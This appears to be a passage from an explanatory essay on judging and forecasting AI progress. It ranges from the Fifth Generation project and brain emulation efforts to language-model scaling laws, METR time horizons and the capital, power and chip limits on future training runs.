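Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up an institute, ICOT, with the country's computer makers. The plan allowed three years for initial research, four for building subsystems and three for a complete prototype. A preliminary report in 1981 had described computers that could translate between languages with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 percent accuracy. The project concentrated on the machine that such applications would need.

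Its designers chose logic programming as the foundation. In most programming languages, the programmer lists the steps the computer should take. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by trying to prove it from them. For example:

- Ann is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Cara.
- X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y.
- X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is an ancestor of Y.

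To check whether Ann is an ancestor of Cara, the computer first tries the first rule, which fails because Ann isn't Cara's parent. It then tries the second rule. Ann is Ben's parent, so the computer only needs to check whether Ben is an ancestor of Cara. The first rule confirms this because Ben is Cara's parent. Prolog, a language that European researchers had developed in the 1970s, already worked this way.

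Engineers measured the speed of such machines in logical inferences per second, roughly the number of times a machine applies a rule each second. A workstation of the time managed about 100,000. ICOT wanted between 100 million and a billion, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. It planned to reach that speed with parallel inference, in which many processors work on a proof at once. One processor could try the first ancestor rule while another tried the second. Two processors could also work on the two halves of the second rule, but their answers would have to use the same person for Z.

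The designers therefore took for granted that people could express the knowledge needed for intelligent behaviour as logical rules, and that faster deduction would then make the rules much more useful. They knew they had to invent a parallel version of logic programming, along with an operating system and the machines to run it.

They did most of that inventing. In 1982 Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist visiting ICOT, designed the language Concurrent Prolog, and the project changed its plans to build on it. Kazunori Ueda at ICOT simplified it, and his version became the basis of the project's language, KL1. Engineers built five models of parallel inference machine, and by ICOT's own figures the largest ones reached the lower end of the speed target. Researchers wrote a parallel database, a legal reasoning system and a theorem prover that settled some open questions in finite algebra.

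But the new languages gave up Prolog's ability to go back and try another rule when the first one leads nowhere. Coordinating this across hundreds of processors is very difficult, so Concurrent Prolog and its descendants used "committed choice". Each rule begins with a quick test called a guard, and the machine picks one rule whose guard succeeds and discards the others. If that rule later fails, the machine cannot go back, so it may miss a proof that exists. Programmers who wanted a full search had to write it themselves, though logic programming was supposed to do this for them.

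The project and its two-year extension cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. Few customers bought the machines because ordinary processors improved so fast that workstations from companies such as Sun could soon do the same work more cheaply. A committee that MITI appointed praised the project's contributions to parallel software, though the committee had an obvious interest in justifying the money. The project also trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists, but it did not produce the knowledgeable machines described in the 1981 report.

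Commercial failure alone is weak evidence against the principle, since a sound idea can lose to a cheaper product. Later hardware provided better evidence. A fast version of Prolog on one modern processor core performs tens of millions of inferences a second, so a large server with many cores falls within ICOT's target range. Programmers still use logic programming for particular jobs, but the extra speed has not turned collections of logical rules into general intelligence, and people still had to write the rules, as they did for Strategic Computing's expert systems.

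### Copying a brain without explaining it

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* in 2008, after a 2007 workshop there. An emulation, in their sense, is a simulation accurate enough to behave as the original brain would. They argued that its builders would need a detailed record of a particular brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but would not need to understand intelligence.

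Their most important assumption was that a simulation can leave out everything below some level of detail without changing how the brain behaves. They listed eleven possible levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions, and estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time for most of these levels. They also extrapolated from hardware trends to project when a million-dollar computer could run such a simulation.

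| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Year a $1 million computer could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Electrical spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most people at the workshop thought that the right level of detail was somewhere between spikes and chemical concentrations. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of ten million in computing power and by 25 years in the estimated date, so the main uncertainty was about biology. The dates were also somewhat optimistic. Frontier, the first supercomputer to sustain 10¹⁸ conventional operations a second, reached that speed in 2022 and cost about $600 million, although lower-precision chips cost much less per operation.

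Sandberg and Bostrom knew that simulating a brain would take more than powerful computers. Somebody would also have to slice and image a whole brain at a resolution of a few nanometres, and software would have to trace every connection. They expected scanning to improve steadily with investment. It would be harder to tell from an image of a dead synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, how strongly it had worked in life. They hoped that researchers could learn how a synapse's appearance relates to its strength by studying samples of living tissue, but nobody knew whether the image contained enough information.

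### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer. He began by simulating a small column of a young rat's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. In 2009 he told an audience that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years.

Markram's team measured a sample of neurons, sorted them into types, and used statistical rules to place and connect typical neurons, rather than copying a particular brain. In 2015 they published a reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They used the rules to predict connections that nobody had measured, and the simulated tissue reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue. This was an impressive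 way to combine scattered data, but the simulated tissue had no body and no task, so nobody could test whether it did what a rat's cortex does for a rat.

By then Markram had a much larger programme. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of two flagship research projects that were each to receive about €1 billion over ten years. Its best-known goal was to simulate the human brain. Many neuroscientists had doubts from the start, and in 2014 the project's leaders removed a division that studied cognition from its core plan. In July more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter telling the Commission that the project was too narrow and badly governed. They threatened to boycott it unless an independent review addressed these problems, and the letter eventually collected over 750 signatures. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist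 in London, called the goal of a large-scale human brain simulation "radically premature".

A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and the project replaced the three-person executive that Markram had dominated. It then focused on tools for other researchers. When it ended in September 2023, it had cost €607 million, well below the €1 billion first announced. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers modelled on neurons, and a shared research service called EBRAINS. French hospitals were testing personalised models of patients' brains to help plan epilepsy surgery. Nobody had simulated a human brain in the way Markram had proposed. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

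Neither project directly tested Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, since neither scanned a complete brain and tried to run the result. In the second half of its life, the Human Brain Project was no longer trying very hard to build a single simulation. Some of the critics' objections were about management and about money that other neuroscientists would have liked to spend differently. But the critics were right that a bigger computer could not make up for missing measurements.

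### Worms, flies and a speck of mouse

Small animals are a better test. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the voltages within neurons comes to about 10¹¹ operations a second for each human neuron. At that rate, simulating the worm's neurons would take about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, which a single good graphics card can provide. This probably overstates the need, since the worm's neurons have far fewer connections than ours. Hardware has not been the obstacle for years, yet no published simulation reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

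The map shows which neurons touch, but it leaves out much of the signalling between them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues at Princeton reported that when they activated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, the wiring alone often predicted the responses badly. Some signals travelled through chemicals that neurons release outside their synapses, which a map of synapses does not show.

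Researchers have done better with the fruit fly. In 2024 an international group published a map of the connections in an adult female's entire brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the map into a simple simulation in which all neurons had the same electrical properties and differed only in their connections and in whether they excited or inhibited other neurons. When they stimulated the simulated taste neurons for sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions. This supports the idea that a simulation can reproduce some behaviour without most of the biology. However, feeding is a fast reflex, and the model did not include learning or changing states such as hunger.

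In 2025 another group mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, about 166,000 neurons, which gives modellers the circuits that move its legs and wings. The same year the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the mouse's brain. The map contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and the project also recorded how tens of thousands of the neurons responded to videos. Researchers have also simulated an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, but they had to estimate most of its connections from averages, as Markram's team had done. So in 2026 the largest simulations still lack enough data, because the best data cover only small brains or parts of brains.

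### Telling a wrong principle from an unfinished effort

A programme that misses its goal may have needed more work, better computers or a different idea. Its supporters usually prefer one of the first two explanations, because either would justify more funding. They are sometimes right, as the supporters of neural networks were.

Slow hardware is the easiest explanation for a programme's failure to test, because computers keep improving whether or not the programme survives. The Fifth Generation's speed target is now commonplace, so slow machines cannot explain why logic programming fell short. Researchers can test the same explanation for brain simulation with the worm, which is so small that computing power hardly matters. But biologists can name several things that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out and are measuring them, while nobody has a similar list of missing measurements that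 would turn logical rules into general intelligence. The principle behind emulation may still be right, but the remaining work is hard to estimate because it includes finding out which details matter.

It is harder to rule out that a method only needs more work. Lenat could always say that Cyc needed more knowledge, and no experiment could show that the next ten million assertions would be useless. Counting assertions measured only how much work the team had done. Lenat could also have given Cyc the same reading test at 100,000, one million and ten million assertions, and published a graph of the scores. Outsiders could then have seen whether the scores were rising and roughly how far they had to go. Flat scores would have been strong evidence against the method, while rising scores might have won him the support he lacked.

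## Predicting a larger system from smaller ones

Developers of language models draw the kind of graph that Lenat could have published for Cyc. They train a series of small models, measure each one's error and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to estimate the error of a model that may cost thousands of times as much. The formula for the curve is called a scaling law. If it holds, a developer can choose a model's size and its amount of data before paying for the large training run.

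The error on these graphs is the model's *loss*. A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because writers can continue most sentences in more than one way.

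### From small models to a plan

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. When data and compute weren't in short supply, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. This is a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Some of the lines extended across more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, so planners could use a small model to predict the loss of a large one without matching its proportions exactly.

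Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. In their own results, a given percentage increase in data reduced the loss slightly more than the same increase in parameters, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they favoured size because larger models learned more from each token. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI, where the team worked, trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Google's DeepMind laboratory used the same amount of data for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

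Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were far too big for their compute budgets. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small could not make full use of their training data, and models that were too large used up the budget before they had been trained on enough data. For each budget, a size in between gave the lowest loss. The team plotted these best sizes against budget and extended the line to Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest of the nine.

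Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used several methods to estimate the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, and got answers from 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this, they used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a standard collection of texts. It also scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent. DeepMind had made other changes too, including a different training algorithm, so the new balance of size and data may not account for the whole gain. But in a more direct test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one with 4.7 billion, close to the size the 2020 formulas recommended.

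These regular lines led to bad advice partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same planned training length for all their models. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to a network's parameters as training nears its end, which lowers the loss. A model measured halfway through a long run hasn't yet had this benefit, so its loss is higher than that of a model trained on the same amount of data in a run planned to end there. Small amounts of data therefore seemed less useful than they were, and the best amount of data seemed to grow more slowly with the budget than it really does. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly, so a line fitted to very small models has a different slope from one fitted to larger models.

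In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because the dataset they recommended would grow too slowly to support the predicted loss. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point. Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and developers have since used far more compute and kept getting better models. The contradiction probably came from the advice about data, not from a limit of the transformer.

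### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss and used a standard approximation for the compute:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

C ≈ 6ND

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The 6 in the compute formula comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

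Fitting the formula gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Suppose the developer now has ten times the compute and splits it evenly. Parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.16, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion. The prediction becomes:

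1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

With ten times the compute, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises only from about 14.4 percent to about 15.5 percent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months, if the chips and power are available.

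The constants themselves turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of its results from the positions and colours of the points on a published graph. When they fitted the same formula, they got:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

One reason to suspect an error was the narrow range DeepMind reported for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the DeepMind researchers then confirmed that the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding added to the problem, because shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

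The table applies both sets of constants to three models. The 2022 column uses the rounded values.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The two columns rank the models in the same order but would lead a planner to different conclusions. At the best split of a budget, making the model 1 percent larger should reduce the loss by as much as adding 1 percent more data. With the 2022 constants, 1 percent more parameters would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by 0.00028 and 1 percent more data by 0.00046, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the old constants call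 for about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla was trained with about that many. With the corrected constants, the two gains are almost equal, at about 0.00028 each, which is consistent with the other two methods and with Chinchilla's training.

The corrected floor is also higher, at 1.82 instead of 1.69, so scaling could reduce Chinchilla's loss by at most about 0.16, not 0.25. However, approaching the floor would take less compute. If the developer always splits compute optimally between model size and training data, halving the distance to the floor takes about 50 times the compute with the new constants, compared with about 90 times with the old ones. Results from models of ordinary size give only a rough estimate of the floor, and the floor matters more the further a planner extrapolates.

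The formula also includes only the cost of training. A company that expects many customers may choose a smaller model than the formula gives and train it for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run for each answer.

### How far a prediction can reach

OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A developer can tune a small model by training it many times with different settings, but doing this with a model of GPT-4's size would cost too much. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI designed its training methods to behave the same way at every scale. OpenAI then fitted a curve to the results of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after training started, without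 using any results from the run, and the prediction was very accurate.

This is the longest successful extrapolation described here, but outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, data or compute. A company is also more likely to publish a prediction that came true than one that failed. Still, the result is useful regardless of what the loss means. If a large run departs from the curve, there may be a fault, and engineers can look for it before spending the whole budget.

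In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found small models to be much less reliable guides. They attribute this mostly to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw one that extrapolated badly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are also harder to tune, with 7.9 percent of combinations coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

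Their smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor, so a search of this size is practical. But the largest model they tested the prediction on had only 268 million parameters, about eight times as many as the largest model used to fit the curve. They found that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, even with careful tuning. They recommend using small experiments mainly to learn which of two designs improves more with size. They did this for a question about the transformer's internal layout that had taken the field years to settle, and got a clear answer from small models. This is enough for many planning decisions, since a developer choosing between two designs doesn't need to know either one's exact loss.

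*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. Nobody has derived the law's constants, or the range over which they hold, from a deeper theory. Planners who extend a curve by a factor of ten thousand are therefore relying on such extrapolations having worked before.

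### What a given loss brings

Customers want to know whether a language model can write a working program or read a contract, but the formula predicts only its loss. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide seemingly sudden changes in ability.

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it completes the task about 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, about 60 percent. A tester who records only finished tasks will see the model go from nearly useless to fairly good while its accuracy on each step rises gradually.

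The formula predicts that the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the constants, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. People who forecast the scores directly also underestimated the improvement. A group of 73 experienced forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, but Hoffmann and colleagues reported 67.6 percent for Chinchilla in March 2022.

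OpenAI tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a set called HumanEval. It based its predictions on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and worked with the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI published in detail, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

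This method requires the small models to succeed at least occasionally, since a success rate of zero has no logarithm. It works for abilities that small models already have in a weak form, but it can't make predictions about problems that no small model can solve, which are often the ones a planner most wants to know about. OpenAI also described a task on which larger models did steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

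Such predictions did poorly in a broader check. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found 18 (39 percent) where performance improved along a simple, predictable curve as the loss fell. On others, performance got worse as the loss fell, or rose and then dropped, or jumped suddenly. Some tasks showed no trend, or were too noisy for a trend to be useful in forecasting.

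The apparent trend in performance also depended on the details of the experiment. A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. For one reading task, models trained on one collection of documents appeared to improve faster than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks that two research groups had used. Performance on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and numbers of answer choices.

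The 39 percent figure comes from a single set of experiments, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement might remove some of the irregularity. In one case, a task seemed to have no trend only because the models were too similar, and the trend appeared in the other group's wider range of models. But planners need to know beforehand which tasks will follow a predictable trend, and nobody has a reliable way to tell.

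Loss is more useful for comparing models than for forecasting what they can do. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when their designs differ. If this holds, a developer who can reach a given loss for less money gets the same abilities. For a loss that nobody has reached yet, the developer still has to build the model to find out what it can do.

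### When the curve levels off

A growing share of training compute goes into reinforcement learning, where developers can measure the model's success rate directly, so the measurement is closer to the ability itself. However, a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, and in practice it often levels off well below that.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time studying how the success rate grows. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which in simplified notation is:

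R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

R is the success rate after the model has used an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_half is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. For their best method, s was about 2. With that value, a model has made 80 percent of its possible gain at twice C_half and 94 percent at four times C_half, so compute beyond that adds very little.

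In their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. This is a good result, but they extended the curve by only a factor of two, while the prediction of GPT-4's loss extended its curve by a factor of at least ten thousand. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction.

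The ceiling depended heavily on the training setup. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A longer limit on the model's reasoning slowed progress at first but gave a higher ceiling, and so did working on more problems at once. A much larger model did better than the small one with only a sixth of the compute. So a curve that levels off is, on its own, weak evidence that a method has reached its limit, because the ceiling may come from a choice in the training setup, such as less precise arithmetic.

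Short experiments can also lead a developer to the wrong method, because some of the versions that did best with little compute ended up with lower ceilings. Khatri and colleagues think developers can avoid this by fitting the curve early and comparing the estimated ceilings, and their results support this for methods that train stably. But they measured success mostly on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection as the training problems. In runs that used fewer problems at a time, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while scores on the held-back problems kept rising, so a planner who watched only the fitted curve would have missed the difference.

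A ceiling is also hard to estimate from a run that hasn't come near it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that results usually level off late, after more compute than most training runs can use. Some researchers therefore use a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the success rate. In tests, both formulas accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in the available results on average. Predictions for up to twice the compute were good in mathematics but less dependable for coding and planning tasks.

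The two formulas give very different long-run predictions, because one has a ceiling and the other would eventually pass 100 percent, which is impossible. A planner may not be able to tell from the initial results which formula to use, or when the simpler one will fail.

### Trends fitted to abilities

Because loss is a poor measure of usefulness, some forecasters track abilities directly and plot them over time. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which is called the model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much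 faster.

The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February 2026. In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

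The horizon's doubling time depends on which models are included in the trend. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. These differences compound over time. The table shows where each trend would lead in two years from a horizon of 12 hours, with 40 hours to a working week.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years |
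|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | About 3,500 hours, or 88 working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | About 570 hours, or 14 working weeks |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | About 160 hours, or 4 working weeks |

A planner could reasonably defend any of these rows. The recent models are more relevant if progress has sped up, but there are fewer of them, so one unusual model can change the slope of the line. Later estimates fall near the middle row. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. In June the AI company Anthropic put it at roughly four months.

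These trends also lack a scaling law's link between the amount of compute a developer chooses to use and the result. The horizon trend relates ability only to the date, which doesn't cause progress. The progress comes from larger budgets, better chips and several changes of method, including the spread of reinforcement learning, and the trend can't show what would happen if one of these slowed down. Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of compute much easier to forecast than the abilities it will bring. They leave open whether abilities will keep pace with compute or whether each further step will need many times more.

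By the spring of 2026 METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. To locate the halfway point, it needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks, and one more success or failure can change it a lot. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as not robust. More capable models have come out since.

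Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. If METR wanted a hundred tasks that each take a person a week, and had three people do each one to get a fair estimate of the time, it would need 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six person-years. At the faster doubling times, the new tasks might be too easy for models within a year or so of being finished.

Other tests have the same problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that too few long-range AI forecasts have come due to show how good the forecasters are. They advise governments to watch several indicators, including time horizons, and to agree in advance on what would make them change their plans.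 One trigger they suggest is an AI system that completes several-week software projects without help. METR's current tasks could not confirm that a model had reached this point, because they can reliably measure only up to 16 hours of work.

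## Committing money and hardware before the result is known

A developer planning a very large training run in 2030 can't wait to see whether present trends last until then. A new power station takes three to five years, and by late 2026 customers had already booked almost all the memory chips that factories would make for AI in 2027 and 2028. Planners therefore work backwards from the model they expect to train, and sign contracts for land, electricity and chips years before anyone can test it.

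*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of technology companies' spending, describes two data centres in Texas and Louisiana expected to cost $41 billion. Meta has promised a fifth of that and will start paying rent on the buildings in 2028 and 2029, probably to run models that nobody has designed yet.

### How much companies have committed

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as buildings and servers. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $250 billion in 2024, going by Fitzgerald's figures, and $410 billion in 2025, by a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. They raised their forecasts for 2026 during the year:

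| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October forecasts add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. AI accounts for most of the growth, though some of the spending is for other things. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025 and fell to $62 billion the following year.

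Moody's, a credit-rating agency, looked at the same four companies plus Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), the agency expected the six to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Their businesses brought in $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026, so they have to borrow or find other investors.

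OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. In July, Hess (2026) reported a higher figure of $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, and a company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the $856 billion covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may be a change of definition.

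OpenAI's disclosed contracts come to less. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler put them at $614 billion by 2030 if every project goes ahead on schedule, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. A data centre that Microsoft builds for OpenAI appears in both companies' plans, so adding these totals together would count some money twice.

### Power, chips, data and time

Money can buy a larger training run only if the electricity and hardware exist. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 report by the research institute Epoch AI, examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated how large a run each physical limit would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

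| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million, in units of Nvidia's H100 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the run | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

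Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its estimate started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the whole run needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's demand, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

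By September 2026, the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. That is 35 times the power Llama 3.1 needed and about a sixth of the 6 gigawatts forecast for the largest training runs of 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, had by then widened that forecast to between 4 and 16 gigawatts. They also found that the power used to train a frontier model had been more than doubling every year, so reaching 6 gigawatts by 2030 would not require growth to speed up.

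Getting a grid connection has become harder, though. Key4biz reports that it can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, and that several American projects are arranging their own power generation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the equipment to power the chips would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the generators. Its main difficulty is getting them built in time.

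The 2024 study named two bottlenecks in chip production, the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory and the supply of fast memory. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow 39-fold in four years, while training compute would grow 256-fold if it grew fourfold a year. Developers would have to make up the difference by giving single runs a larger share of the world's chips, training for longer or using the chips more efficiently, and none of these can continue indefinitely.

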